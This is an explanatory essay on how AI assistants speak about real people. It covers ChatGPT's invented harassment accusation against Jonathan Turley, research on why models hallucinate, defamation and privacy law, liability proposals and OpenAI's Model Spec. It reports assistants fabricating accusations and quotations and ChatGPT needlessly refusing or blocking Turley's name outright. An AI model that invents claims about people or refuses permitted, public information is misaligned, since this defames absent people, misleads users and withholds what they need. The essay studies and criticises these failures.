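# How AI assistants should speak about named living people

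## How an assistant comes to say something about a real person

AI assistants, such as ChatGPT, are products that use a language model to answer questions and carry out tasks. People often ask them about other people, for example about a senator's voting record, a surgeon's reputation or a prospective landlord. Assistants sometimes accuse people of things that never happened, and sometimes withhold facts that anyone could read in a newspaper. It is hardest to decide what an assistant should do when the facts are disputed, or when the person has no public role or is a critic of the assistant or its maker.

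### The accusation against Jonathan Turley

In an early, well-documented case from spring 2023, Eugene Volokh, a law professor at the University of California, Los Angeles, was studying who is responsible when a chatbot produces falsehoods. He asked ChatGPT whether sexual harassment by professors had been a problem at American law schools, and requested "at least five examples, together with quotes from relevant newspaper articles". The fourth example named Jonathan Turley, a law professor and regular media commentator. According to ChatGPT's answer, a former student at Georgetown University Law Center had accused Turley of making sexual remarks and trying to touch her during a school trip to Alaska. The answer gave a Washington Post article dated March 21, 2018, as its source and included a quotation from it.

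None of this had happened. In *Defamed by ChatGPT* (2023), Turley pointed out that he taught at George Washington University and never at Georgetown, that he had not taken students on a trip in 35 years, and that nobody had ever accused him of harassment. The Washington Post looked for its supposed article and did not find it, according to its report *ChatGPT sometimes makes up facts* (2023). In the only piece from that month that mentioned Turley, he talked about a former student, the lawyer Michael Avenatti. Three of the five examples appeared to be false. CJR, a journalism review, reports that ChatGPT had earlier given Volokh a false claim that a public figure, identified only as R.R., had pleaded guilty to wire fraud, along with an invented Reuters quotation to support it.

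Turley had sometimes asked news outlets for corrections. This time there was no editor to call.

### Answers from memory

ChatGPT's list was a memory answer, meaning that the model wrote it from its training without looking anything up. Training gives a model tendencies about which words are likely to follow which, rather than a file on each person. When a user requests a harassment case with a newspaper quotation, the model produces the details such an entry usually has, such as a law school, a complaint and a date. If the training text contained no true entry, the model can still write something that looks like one. This is usually called a hallucination, a fluent statement that neither the sources nor the facts support.

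It is tempting to blame bad training data, and Turley himself suggested "garbage in, garbage out". That can be a cause, but it isn't a necessary one. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, prove that a model fitted in the standard way to entirely true text will still make errors. The crux is facts that follow no pattern. Spelling has rules that a model can pick up from examples, whereas nothing about a person's name predicts a birthday. For such arbitrary facts they show that, with at least 99% probability,

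error rate ≥ s − 2/E − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

where N is the number of training examples, s is the share of them that are the only mention of their fact, E is the smallest number of plausible wrong answers to any question (364 for a birthday), and δ measures how far the model's probabilities are out of line with the frequencies in its training text. For birthdays 2/E is only about half a percentage point, though it would be large for a yes-or-no question. The term with N shrinks as the training data grow, and ordinary training tends to keep δ small, so for birthdays what remains is roughly s. If a fifth of birthday facts appear exactly once in the text, a model fresh from this first stage of training should get at least about a fifth of them wrong.

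This is why assistants make more mistakes about people who are rarely mentioned. Models seldom get Einstein's birthday wrong, because their training text repeats it. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3, an open model, for Kalai's birthday three times, telling it to answer only if it knew, and got three different wrong dates. When asked for the title of Kalai's dissertation, three assistants each gave a different title, year and university, and none got the title or the year right. A survey, *Large Language Models Hallucination* (2025), also lists rarely mentioned subjects among the main causes of hallucination. Another is outdated knowledge, because what a model learned stays fixed after training and doesn't include, for example, a later acquittal.

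Accusations raise a further difficulty because the true answer to "what did this person do?" is often "nothing", and training text hardly ever contains that answer for a private person, meaning someone with no public role about whom little reliable material exists. Everyone has a birthday, and it is probably recorded somewhere, but for most people there is no written statement that they have never stood trial for fraud.

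*Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2026) reports that models made fewer errors on questions about pairs of scientists when at least one was very famous. But the errors came from a learned link between a name and an attribute, such as an institution, role or award, which could override the condition that should have decided the question. Something similar may have led a model to place Turley, a law professor in Washington, at a different Washington law school, but nobody has tested that.

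A model can also decline to answer. IBM's *Anthropic's microscope cracks open the AI black box* describes how researchers at Anthropic, which makes the assistant Claude, traced what happens inside the model when a question contains an unfamiliar name. Claude declined by default, as it did when asked about an invented man, Michael Batkin. When the researchers switched on the internal signals that mark a name as familiar, Claude instead gave plausible but false details about him. If a private person shares a name with someone notorious, that name might switch on the same signals without any intervention, although the experiment did not show this.

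*The Commit-Abstain Circuit* (Nguyen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) found a related pattern in ten smaller models, using questions that had no answer or came without the information needed to answer them. Components that favour answering acted early, while those that favour abstention (declining or admitting ignorance) acted later and were often too weak to reverse the outcome. So a model can contain the information that a question is unanswerable and still answer it.

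The wording of a question also affects how often models make things up. In *PHANTOMBENCH*, Jung and Gonen (2026) asked models about tens of thousands of made-up terms, events and works. Models invented answers about twice as often when the question assumed the thing existed as when it asked whether the thing existed. The test leaves out names of people, but a question about a person can easily make the same kind of assumption. A review in Jotwell, a site where legal scholars discuss each other's work, gives the example of asking which crimes a certain professor has been convicted of, to which a model might reply with a made-up list. Volokh's request for at least five examples was much milder, but it also discouraged the reply that there were only two good ones.

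### Answers from documents and from the user

Looking things up removes some of these problems. In a retrieval answer, the system writes from documents it has just fetched, usually with citations. But the search can still return pages about a different person with the same name. A page may also be wrong or out of date, and the model can misreport an accurate page.

The Turley case supplied an example within days. When reporters at the Post put Volokh's query to Microsoft's Bing, which combined a language model with web search, Bing repeated the false accusation and cited, among other sources, Turley's own newspaper column explaining that it was false. The citation was real this time, and a reader who clicked on it would have found the denial, but one who simply took it as proof would have been worse off than with no citation.

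In the third route the user supplies the material, such as a complaint to summarise, notes for a job reference, or a draft post about a neighbour. If the user is mistaken or malicious, the assistant may restate a falsehood in better prose. The model may also add to the material or distort it. *A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models* (Cossio, 2025) separates output that contradicts the supplied text (intrinsic hallucination) from output that conflicts with the training data or the world (extrinsic hallucination). A summary that matches the user's notes can still defame someone if the notes are false. Cossio also lists an overly confirmatory tendency among the prompt-related causes of hallucination, and a user with a grievance gives the model many claims to confirm.

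Assistants in real products combine sources of information. An assistant may search, find little, and fill the gap from memory in the same paragraph, without showing the reader which claims came from the search and which from memory.

### When a false statement is defamatory

Defamation covers falsehoods that damage a person's reputation, so it doesn't cover a wrong birthday. The law differs by country, but the usual American elements make a good working definition. *Defamation*, a guide from the digital rights group Electronic Frontier Foundation, takes them from the Restatement (Second) of Torts, an influential summary of American case law.

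A defamation claim requires a statement of fact that someone could check. Digital Media Law Project's *Defamation* gives "Bill is a jerk" as an example that fails this test, but a checkable accusation still counts as a statement of fact if the speaker calls it an opinion. The statement must be false in substance, so an error in a detail does not count if the gist is true. It must be about an identifiable person, named or not, and reach someone other than that person. It must also harm the person's reputation, though some jurisdictions presume damage when the statement accuses the person of a crime such as fraud or attacks their professional standing. The speaker must have been at least careless. Public figures in the United States must meet a higher standard and prove "actual malice", which means that the speaker knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was.

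In The Volokh Conspiracy's *What "Publication" Means in Defamation Cases*, Volokh argues that a private chat with a bot counts as publication, since defamation law has always covered letters and telephone calls to a single recipient. When Turley's case arose, it was unsettled whether Section 230, the American statute that shields online services from liability for what third parties post, also protects a company from claims over its own chatbot's words.

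Checking every fact about a stranger's illness addresses the risk of defamation, but not of invasion of privacy. Under the Restatement, a person may be liable for giving publicity to a true fact about someone's private life if the disclosure would be highly offensive to a reasonable person and the public has no legitimate concern with it. First Amendment Watch's *Privacy* states that truth is no defence. However, the fact must generally reach the public at large, and one chat reply would not normally do that. SeltzerWiki's *Privacy Torts* also reproduces the Restatement's caveat that it is not firmly established whether such liability is compatible with the First Amendment.

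### Allegation, charge, conviction, acquittal

Many damaging statements about people concern the law, where small changes in wording can change the meaning. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Legal Terms Glossary* defines an allegation as "something that someone says happened" and a charge as the law that the police believe the defendant has broken. An indictment is a formal charge from a grand jury, a group of citizens who have heard the government's evidence and found enough to justify a trial. Only a conviction is a judgment of guilt, and a higher court can still reverse it. An acquittal means that the prosecution has not proven guilt beyond a reasonable doubt, which is weaker than a finding of innocence. "She was charged with fraud" can therefore be true when "she committed fraud" is false, even if both statements rest on the same court record. If a jury has acquitted her, "she was charged"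 is misleading unless the sentence also mentions the acquittal.

Attribution, which means saying who makes a claim and where, is the ordinary remedy for a contested claim, but it has limits. American law can hold a person liable for repeating someone else's defamatory statement even if they properly name the source. The Digital Media Law Project gives the example of a witness who wrongly says that a driver was drunk. Quoting the witness does not by itself protect the person who repeats the claim. Accurate, attributed reports of official proceedings get more protection. The Turley output also used attribution. It said only that a complaint alleged he had harassed someone and that a newspaper had reported it, but neither the complaint nor the article existed.

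### Two errors and who pays for them

An assistant can err by making a false or unfair statement about a person, or by needlessly refusing to say what is true and public. Both happened in the Turley case. When the Post's reporters put Volokh's question to the free version of ChatGPT, it declined, citing a policy against offensive or harmful content. Yet this was a serious question about a real problem, and two of the original five examples were apparently accurate.

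By late 2024 the refusal had gone further. 404 Media's *Not Just 'David Mayer'* describes how ChatGPT broke off any conversation in which the user typed "Jonathan Turley", "Jonathan Zittrain" (a Harvard law professor) or "David Mayer". Turley had not sued OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, and told 404 Media that the company had never contacted him. In *Ghosted by ChatGPT* (2024), he described his treatment as defamation followed by deletion. Blocking a name prevents true statements as well as false ones about the intended person and everyone else with that name.

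A false accusation mostly harms the person described, who is not in the conversation. Turley found out because Volokh emailed him, but someone who loses a job interview because of a chatbot's answer may never learn why. The accusation also harms the user who believes it. A needless refusal harms the user first, and then anyone the information would have protected, such as the next client of a real fraudster. The user can at least see an open refusal and look elsewhere, but has no such warning when a false accusation is fluent and includes a date and a newspaper.

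The way developers score models has tended to reward guessing. Most of the prominent tests that Kalai and colleagues examined give a point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know", so a guess can only help. They propose stating a confidence threshold, t, in the question and deducting t/(1 − t) points for each wrong answer. At a threshold of 0.9, a model loses nine points for a mistake, so answering raises its expected score only when it is more than 90% likely to be right. They grant that the ideal penalty might reflect the real harm of an error, but think this is impractical to set because it varies with the problem, the application and the users. As proposed, the scheme doesn't require a larger penalty for a false accusation than for a wrong birthday.

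### The accountant with a convicted namesake

Suppose that Jana Holt, an invented person, is an accountant in a town. A court elsewhere has convicted another Jana Holt of fraud, and newspapers covered the trial. A user thinking of hiring the accountant asks an assistant whether Jana Holt can be trusted.

A bad answer would be "Be careful. Jana Holt has a conviction for fraud." That is true of a different Jana Holt, but in reply to this user it is a false statement about the accountant. It accuses her of a crime and bears directly on her professional standing. Any of the three routes could produce this answer. The trial may be the only thing linked to the name in the model's memory, it may fill the first page of search results, or the user may paste in an article about it and ask for a warning to send to friends.

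The answer "I can't comment on private individuals" would accuse nobody, but it would be too cautious to be useful. It would leave the user to search for the name online, find the trial, and make the same mistake without help.

A better answer first has to settle which Jana Holt the user means and what, beyond the name, ties a given page to her. If the assistant can't tell the two women apart, should it mention the conviction at all, given that a warning about a namesake may prevent a mix-up or cause one? Was there a conviction or only a charge, and has an appeal changed the outcome? If a search finds nothing against the accountant, how much does that prove? Since trustworthiness is partly a matter of judgment, should the assistant offer its own or point to what the user could check, such as a professional register? Would any of these answers change if she had a public role, or if the only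 evidence against her were an angry former client's review?

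## Arguments about the care an assistant owes the people it describes

An assistant that confuses an accountant with a fraudster cannot compensate her, so most of the theoretical writing is about what the company behind the assistant owes her. Much of it concerns American defamation law, but the arguments depend on questions that would matter to a careful speaker anywhere, such as what to check before repeating an accusation and whether a warning excuses a mistake.

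### Responsibility for words that nobody wrote

After experimenting with ChatGPT, Volokh argued in *Large Libel Models?* (2023) that ordinary defamation law can apply to an AI company. In The Volokh Conspiracy's *Knowing/Reckless Falsehood Theories in "Large Libel Models" Lawsuits Against AI Companies*, he answers the objection that nobody at OpenAI wrote, edited or read the sentence about Turley by comparing the company to a bookshop. A bookshop doesn't write its books, but it becomes liable if it keeps selling one after learning that it contains a particular libel. Volokh thinks an AI company should be at least as liable, because it built the program that produces the words and so has more control than a bookshop. He also thinks AI output deserves as much First Amendment protection as the New York Times, but that wouldn't rule out libel suits, since people can sue the New York Times for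 libel.

The harder part is fault. A company knows that its program will sometimes invent things, but when it designs the program it doesn't know that it will invent a guilty plea by R.R. Volokh doesn't expect courts to treat that general knowledge as actual malice. But once R.R. shows the company that the Reuters quotation doesn't exist and that there is no record of a prosecution, someone there knows that this particular statement is false, or at least probably false. Volokh compares a company that then does nothing to a newspaper whose staff never listened to tapes that might have cleared the man they were accusing. The Supreme Court held that a jury could find actual malice in the newspaper's case.

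He proposes a filter that compares each answer with a table of assertions known to be false before the user sees it. Models rephrase things, so the filter would miss some versions and block some harmless sentences. He asks only for reasonable steps, and thinks a company whose model scores near the 90th percentile on the bar exam can probably check an answer for one man's name next to one false claim of a conviction. The filter would target specific false claims, whereas ChatGPT later blocked Turley's name itself.

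Notifying the company works best when its assistant has made something up. If the assistant accurately reports a credible source's allegation and the person denies it, Volokh is inclined to think that the company shouldn't have to investigate who is right. This seems sensible, since anyone can check in minutes whether a quotation exists, while a court might need a year to decide whether an angry client's complaint is true. But it means his theory gives little help with contested claims, though an assistant could at least mention the denial.

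Notice also doesn't protect people who never learn what an assistant tells others about them. For private figures, who usually need to prove only negligence, Volokh applies a test from product liability: whether a reasonable alternative design would have prevented the harm. In The Volokh Conspiracy's *More Negligence Theories in "Large Libel Models" Lawsuits Against AI Companies*, he suggests checking that quotations are real or, if that isn't feasible, leaving out quotation marks, which make a false report look authentic. He also suggests that the system recheck any answer that seems to allege misconduct. When he asked GPT-4 for law professors convicted of crimes, it named one who had supposedly faced plagiarism allegations, then withdrew the claim when he asked for more detail. If a follow-up question can expose an error, the product could run that check automatically. One retraction is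 weak evidence, though, because a model might also withdraw a true allegation when questioned.

### Judging the design instead of the intent

In *Where's the Liability in Harmful AI Speech?*, Henderson, Hashimoto and Lemley (2023) also oppose blanket immunity, but they expect existing law to miss most cases. They report that ChatGPT 3.5 falsely stated that a court had found Lemley liable for misappropriating trade secrets, perhaps because he writes about trade secret law.

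Actual malice depends on what a speaker knew, and a model has no state of mind. The company may never have seen the statement, and the user who passes it on may honestly believe it, so perhaps nobody is liable. The test can also reward companies for not checking answers, because staff who review and correct them leave evidence that the company knew about a problem. Section 230 may further discourage companies from stepping in, because a system that only quotes other people's pages has a better claim to immunity than one that rewrites them to remove something vicious.

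Henderson and colleagues would therefore drop the state-of-mind requirement for AI speech and judge the system's design by an objective standard. A company would be liable only if it had not used standard practices for reducing false statements, and companies that followed best practice would have a safe harbour. One such practice might be to correct persistent errors after notice. They warn that a complaint alone shouldn't be enough to require a correction, because people have invented lawsuits and judgments to get accurate but damaging information about themselves removed from the internet. The proposal's weakness is that if no company rechecks accusations, a company that fails to recheck them is still following standard practice, unless somebody outside the industry helps decide which practices count.

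Lidsky and Daves (2025), in *Inevitable Errors*, are more forgiving. They consider some hallucination unavoidable, and sometimes even desirable, and want defamation law to leave "breathing space" for it. Companies would have to warn users about hallucinations and keep search records for a limited time. Beyond these duties, the law would treat companies as distributors, like Volokh's bookshop, and users who carelessly spread a hallucinated libel as bad journalists. Their view may carry some weight because Lidsky, according to the Hoover Institution, is a co-reporter for the new Restatement on defamation and privacy.

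The record-keeping duty addresses a real problem. According to Jotwell's review of Volokh, a private person may learn from a friend that a certain question produces a libel but have no way to find out which neighbours or employers have seen it. Records could help prove the harm, though they would reduce the privacy of everyone who asked. Distributor status is harder to defend, because people harmed before anyone gives notice would bear the loss themselves. The fact that some errors are inevitable doesn't show that a particular one was, or excuse a company from taking precautions.

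Schneier and Sanders (2026), in *If an AI Chatbot Misleads You, Who Is to Blame?*, argue that a company that hired people to write its summaries would be responsible for their mistakes, and should not escape that responsibility by replacing them with software. They are content for some AI products to become unviable as a result. The comparison is persuasive about who should pay, but it doesn't set the standard of care, because an American senator defamed by a human writer would still have to prove actual malice.

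### Whether liability would silence assistants

The main argument against liability is that it would suppress true statements along with false ones. The Free Speech Center's *How does the First Amendment govern liability for AI* applies the reasoning of *New York Times v. Sullivan*, the 1964 case that introduced the actual malice standard. In that case, the Supreme Court warned that fear of damages "dampens the vigor and limits the variety of public debate".

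Volokh accepts, in The Volokh Conspiracy's *"Large Libel Models" Lawsuits, the Aggregate Costs of Liability*, that lawsuits are expensive even for a company that wins, and that companies may respond by limiting answers that name real people. Unlike a reporter, a model may not reliably distinguish a senator from a shopkeeper, so precautions meant for the shopkeeper could soften its answers about the senator. Large companies could absorb the cost of lawsuits more easily than new ones. Henderson and colleagues foresee systems that say only nice things about people, or nothing, and so conceal the truth about a sexual predator. They cite a California case in which former employers gave glowing references for a school administrator who went on to assault a student.

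In reply, Volokh notes that carmakers and other manufacturers face the same costs, and that the threat of these costs gives them a reason to design safer products. Abraham (2025) argues that liability insurance creates breathing space for speech, while insurers try to restrain excessive risk-taking. Volokh fears, however, that AI companies may be unable to buy this insurance. Jotwell's reviewer thinks it is more reasonable to fear too little liability than too much, given how readily Congress protected internet companies in the 1990s.

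A narrow rule would also be less likely to chill accurate speech. Liability for invented quotations, or for repeating a falsehood after notice, gives no reason to withhold an accurately reported conviction. The James Madison Institute's *AI, Free Speech, and Fitting LLMs Into Existing Law* (2025) is sceptical of wider liability, but even it would allow some claims where, among other conditions, there was concrete harm and unreasonable inaction after notice. The harm condition would be hardest on private people, for the reason Jotwell gives. Dickinson (2026), in *Law Proofing the Future*, would rather rely on existing common law, because special rules for new technology tend to entrench the largest companies.

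### Warnings, first drafts and leading questions

Companies warn users that assistants make mistakes, and a reader who takes the warning seriously will trust the output less. The judge in Walters v OpenAI, an American case, gave weight to such warnings. In The Volokh Conspiracy's *Large Libel Models*, Volokh thinks they should count for little, because users who accept a disclaimer can at most give up their own rights, not those of the person described. A newspaper can't avoid liability for calling a man a child molester by adding that the claim might be inaccurate. Even someone who repeats a libel while saying they don't believe it can be liable. Labelling the text as fiction may work, but companies don't sell general assistants as tools that produce only fiction.

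Henderson and colleagues accept that a disclaimer matters if it makes the reader disbelieve the statement. They doubt that it often does, since OpenAI's app listing promised "Instant Answers" and courts have sanctioned lawyers who trusted ChatGPT's invented cases. In *What Walters v OpenAI tells us about AI hallucinations and defamation liability*, Tedone (2026) expects the courts' reliance on warnings to become harder to sustain as people trust assistants more.

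A general warning can't help a reader tell true answers from false ones, because it appears under both. A specific one, such as "The court report doesn't say whether this is the accountant", is much more useful, because the user then knows what to check. It may still leave the user suspicious of the accountant.

A related defence is that the answer is only a starting point for the user's own research. In *The First Stab Theory*, on The Volokh Conspiracy, Volokh considers this perhaps the best argument for immunity and compares it to the protection for people who report suspected child abuse to the police in good faith. The police are supposed to investigate such reports, but a patient choosing a doctor probably won't investigate. If a search returns a false malpractice finding against a hypothetical Dr Jane Schmane, the patient loses nothing by picking someone else. Enough such choices could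 ruin her practice, and she gets no hearing at which to answer the charge.

Finally, a company can blame the question. According to Mind Matters (2025), a commentary site critical of the company, Google argued in a suit by the activist Robby Starbuck that he had himself elicited at least some of the answers he complained about. Henderson and colleagues show why this defence depends on the prompt, using an invented Brian Lee. A user might ask:

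1. what the assistant can tell them about Brian Lee;
2. what crimes Brian Lee has committed;
3. for factual support for the argument that he committed a robbery on a given night;
4. for a story about a robber named Brian Lee.

If the answer falsely calls Lee a robber, they would treat it as a factual assertion in the first case and probably in the second. The fourth user asked for fiction and is the one at fault if they pass it off as fact. The third case is ambiguous, because the user may want help with a story or may believe the accusation. It may also be the most dangerous for Lee, since a user who already suspects him would receive invented evidence. An assistant could avoid the ambiguity by offering only evidence it has found, or by saying it found none.

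The defence is stronger when people look themselves up, because a false answer that only its subject reads isn't defamation. It is still a reason to wonder what other users see.

### The accuracy paradox

Most of these proposals aim to make answers more accurate. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Li, Yi and Chen (2025) argue that focusing narrowly on accuracy can leave other harms untouched or make them worse, which they call the accuracy paradox. They contrast accuracy with the goals of trustworthy output, individual autonomy and social progress. An assistant that is usually right can create false certainty and make users less likely to check its answers. It can also flatter the user, oversimplify, or suggest a consensus that doesn't exist. They want regulators to stop treating accuracy as sufficient, though they don't oppose improving it.

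OpenAI made a similar point in its GPT-4 report, warning that hallucinations can become more dangerous as models become more truthful. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Communications Can Be Defamatory Even If Readers Realize There's a Considerable Risk* quotes this warning. Arbel and Mungan (2019) had already described a parallel effect of strict defamation rules, which make statements seem more reliable, so that a falsehood that gets published anyway can do its target more damage.

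A more accurate assistant can do more harm to the people it describes if readers also trust it more. Suppose, using invented figures, that an early assistant gets 10 accusations in 100 wrong and readers believe 30% of the false ones, so that they believe 3 false accusations in every 100. If a later version gets only 4 wrong but readers believe 90% of those, the figure rises to 3.6. If the later version got 2 wrong, it would fall to 1.8. The outcome depends on how fast trust grows compared with how fast errors fall. Li and colleagues measure neither, and argue instead from concepts and legal texts.

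For false accusations, the paradox is a reason to improve accuracy faster and to express doubt where it exists. Accuracy would have prevented two of the examples that Li and colleagues give, the story about Turley and ChatGPT's false claim that a Norwegian user had murdered his children. Their argument applies better to answers that are accurate but unfair. An answer can pass a fact check even if it reports a charge without the later acquittal, or mentions one complaint about a surgeon and leaves out 20 years of good work.

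### Weighing value against expected harm

A simple rule brings false statements and needless refusals into one calculation. The assistant makes a claim only if

V > p × H

where V is the claim's value to the user, p is the probability that it is false, and H is the harm if it is. (Strictly, a false claim has no value, so V should shrink as p grows, but for small p this hardly matters.) The invented numbers below use an arbitrary scale and return to Jana Holt, the accountant with a convicted namesake.

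| Claim about the accountant | V | p | H | p × H | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| She trained in Leeds | 1 | 0.1 | 2 | 0.2 | Make the claim |
| She has a fraud conviction; only the name matches | 50 | 0.1 | 1,000 | 100 | Don't make it |
| She has a fraud conviction; the court record also matches her date of birth and employer | 50 | 0.01 | 1,000 | 10 | Make the claim |

The same 10% doubt is tolerable for a claim about her training but not for one about a conviction, where p would have to fall below 50/1,000, or 5%. The rule allows a serious accusation when the evidence is good, so it doesn't favour silence in general. It is less precise than it looks, because someone has to estimate all three quantities, and a model may assign high confidence to a claim even when it has confused two women.

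The rule is also too crude because it allows only two options, accusing her or saying nothing. An assistant could instead say, "A court convicted someone of that name, and I can't tell whether it was this accountant." That keeps much of the value and does less harm than accusing her. An assistant should look for wording like this before it weighs value against harm.

### What the calculation leaves out

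Suppose the user is about to hand over their life savings, so V rises from 50 to 200. The rule now permits the accusation on a name match alone, with a one-in-ten chance that it is false, even though the evidence hasn't changed. Jana Holt can reasonably object that a stranger's greater need doesn't make it fair to call her a criminal. If she has a right not to face serious accusations on weak evidence, the assistant needs a minimum standard of evidence that no value of V can override. With that standard, it will sometimes withhold a true accusation.

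People disagree about whether a false belief about someone wrongs her even if nothing follows from it. Wills, writing on English and Canadian libel law, discusses the philosopher Adam Slavny's suggestion that a change in someone's opinion of a person is enough to harm her reputation. On this view, an assistant's false answer about a job candidate does some harm even if the user forgets it and hires her anyway. Wills doesn't share Slavny's intuition.

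Repetition is another gap, because harm can grow faster than the number of users. If value and harm both grew in proportion to the number of people asking, the inequality between them would stay the same. But a doctor who barely notices when one patient leaves has to close the practice when most do. Copies of one model may also repeat the same falsehood to everyone, whereas a thousand gossips would probably make different mistakes and contradict one another. Schneier and Sanders estimate that Google's AI summaries could produce 16,000 errors a second, assuming a 10% error rate and 5 trillion searches a year. That figure is too high if many searches show no summary, and most errors are harmless, but even a tiny fraction of them would affect many people.

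The rule fails completely for true but private facts. If an assistant is certain of someone's medical diagnosis, p is zero, and idle curiosity is enough to justify revealing it. The rule needs another term:

V > p × H + (1 − p) × D

where D is the harm of disclosing the fact if it is true. Even this needs a moral judgment, because a true fraud conviction also harms the fraudster, and most people would not count all of that harm against telling a prospective client. D should include only harm that the person has a fair claim to avoid. Since American privacy law seldom covers a single private chat, an assistant needs a stricter standard than the tort.

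### Why private persons might deserve more care

One reason to treat private persons differently is that the public has less interest in them, which lowers V in the calculation. This is a good reason to withhold facts about a stranger's divorce or illness, but it doesn't explain why a falsehood about a senator would be more acceptable than one about a private person, since a falsehood informs nobody. Public interest also depends as much on the topic as on the person. A local accountant's professional record matters to her clients, while a senator's medical history may matter to voters only if it affects the senator's work.

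Private people also have less power to reply. A senator can call a press conference, which should limit the harm, and American courts have used this reasoning to justify giving private figures more protection. The argument is weaker for assistants than for newspapers, because nobody can reply to a private chat they don't know about. Turley published a denial, and Bing still repeated the accusation. Still, a prominent person is more likely to hear about a false answer and to get the company's attention.

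The remaining ground is that the evidence is thinner, which raises p. This also applies to obscure facts about famous people, and it is a much weaker concern when the assistant has a reliable document that is clearly about the right person. It is the most useful of the three grounds for preventing false statements, because it doesn't require the assistant to sort people into public and private, which Volokh doubts it can do reliably. It doesn't help with true private facts, because better evidence only makes disclosing them more damaging. For those, the assistant has to judge how much of a person's life is anyone else's business.

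## Written rules for assistants, editors and journalists

Developers have begun to write down how they want their assistants to make such judgments, and encyclopedia editors and journalists wrote rules for their own work long before that. The developers' documents include model specifications, which describe how a model should behave; system prompts, which are text the company places ahead of each conversation; and usage policies, which bind customers. A usage policy that bans defamation lets a company close an abusive account, but it doesn't cover what the model should write when an honest user asks about someone who shares a name with a notorious person.

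### OpenAI's Model Spec

OpenAI published the latest version of its specification, the Model Spec, on October 29, 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* presents it as a reorganisation around five values, and Releasebot's *OpenAI Models Updates & Release Notes*, which collects the company's announcements, lists no later revision up to November 24. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), honesty includes being truthful about the model's uncertainty, and care includes considering the circumstances of the people affected and following relevant professional norms. These values extend to an accountant who isn't in the conversation, but they don't specify what the model should write about her.

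The October 2025 version has more specific rules. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, found the two versions similar in philosophy and practice, with the same red lines and essentially the same hierarchy of instructions. One change that concerns people outside the conversation is that OpenAI now puts more emphasis on preventing the exposure of private personal information in explaining the purpose of its firmest rules. The rules below follow the 2025 wording unless another date is given.

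OpenAI (2025) assigns each rule a level of authority. Nobody in a conversation can override a root-level rule. The user or the developer of an app can override a user-level rule with an explicit instruction, and even a hint in the context can override a guideline. A rule's level can matter as much as its wording to the person under discussion, because someone else may switch the rule off without that person knowing.

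The privacy rule bars the model from providing private or sensitive information about people, even if it is available somewhere online. For public figures, the model may give public information that is unlikely to cause harm, such as an official's office phone number but not their personal one. It should cite a source for personal information where possible. OpenAI's *Privacy designed with intelligence* says that the company trains its models to refuse requests for private information that exists online.

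This rejects the common argument that an assistant does no harm by repeating what anyone could look up. A stalker would have a hard time finding an old address on a forgotten web page, but an assistant can find it in seconds. The word "sensitive" is difficult to apply, because a surgeon's disciplinary record is sensitive for the surgeon but is also what a patient needs to know. A model that treats embarrassing facts as sensitive will refuse needlessly.

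The privacy rule also does little about falsehoods, and the 2025 Spec has no section on defamation. In its overview, OpenAI lists "sharing inaccurate and potentially damaging information about a person" as an execution error, alongside giving the wrong dose of a medicine. The suggested remedies include avoiding factual errors, expressing uncertainty and giving users what they need to make their own decisions. Treating most false accusations as mistakes makes sense, since Volokh did not want to defame anyone when he asked about harassment. But the comparison with medicine is limited, because a user has a much stronger reason to check a dose than an accusation against a stranger.

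OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* describe an August 2026 revision that clarified how assistants should handle false or unsupported premises. If a professor has committed no crimes, a question about which crimes the professor has committed contains such a premise, and the model should challenge it before answering.

OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) explains that these rules apply to the model and not to the whole product, which has separate filters and monitoring. ChatGPT's block on the name "Jonathan Turley" therefore probably fell outside the Spec, even though it was a much blunter refusal than anything the Spec recommends. The Spec also partly describes behavior that OpenAI is still working toward. Cornelißen (2026), in *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern*, quotes OpenAI's admission that its models don't yet fully follow it, and *SpecEval* (2025) reports significant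 gaps between such documents and what models do.

### Insults and text that the user supplies

Under OpenAI's rule on abuse, the model should avoid "gratuitous abuse, harassment, or negativity toward individuals" unless someone explicitly asks for it. In one example, a user complains that a coworker types slowly, and the model should sympathise without joining in with sarcasm. In another, a short and balding computer science professor asks to be roasted, and the model should oblige.

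Unlike the professor, the coworker hasn't agreed to the jokes. The exception still covers any explicit request that doesn't break another rule, such as the ban on hateful content about protected groups, so a user could probably get a roast of the coworker. A joke about typing is defensible because a reader won't take it as an allegation, but an invented affair is harder to defend. OpenAI describes truthfulness as another user-level default, which yields to explicit instructions, so the user can switch off two of the protections at once. OpenAI's usage policies, which prohibit defamation, would still apply to the user.

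Under a separate, root-level rule, the model should transform text that the user has provided, for example by translating or summarising it, even if the result contains material that the model would normally withhold. In OpenAI's example, the model should turn an alumni directory into a spreadsheet of names, class years and telephone numbers, although it wouldn't look up those numbers itself. It may not add disallowed material, fill in missing parts, or treat a link or title as a reason to fetch the rest. The exception covers only information, so an agent may summarise a complaint for the user but needs a separate justification to email it to the person's employer.

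OpenAI's reason is that the user already has the text, so transforming it adds little risk. This reasoning works well for the directory but less well for an accusation. A user's angry, misspelt post calling a neighbour a thief does harm when other people read and believe it, and they are more likely to believe a fluent version, even if the model has added no claims. Refusing to help would be too strict, because people with true complaints also need help with their spelling. The model could correct the grammar and suggest that the user separate what they saw from what they suspect, which would improve a true complaint as well.

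### How the rules treat the company and its critics

OpenAI repeats its commitment never to use system messages to intentionally compromise objectivity in its own products, such as ChatGPT. That rules out a hidden instruction to disparage someone suing the company, but not a bias the model picked up in training. OpenAI encourages outside developers to follow the same principle but doesn't require it, so a business that builds a chatbot on an OpenAI model has more freedom to slant what the chatbot says about a rival.

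One of the goals in the 2025 preamble, however, is to protect OpenAI from legal and reputational harm. OpenAI says the preamble should help resolve ambiguities in the rules, though it isn't a direct instruction to the model. Questions about a company's critics are often ambiguous, and the company's reputation is a poor guide to answering them. OpenAI may well have meant the goal to cover embarrassing outputs and not accurate criticism. If so, it could easily add a sentence saying that.

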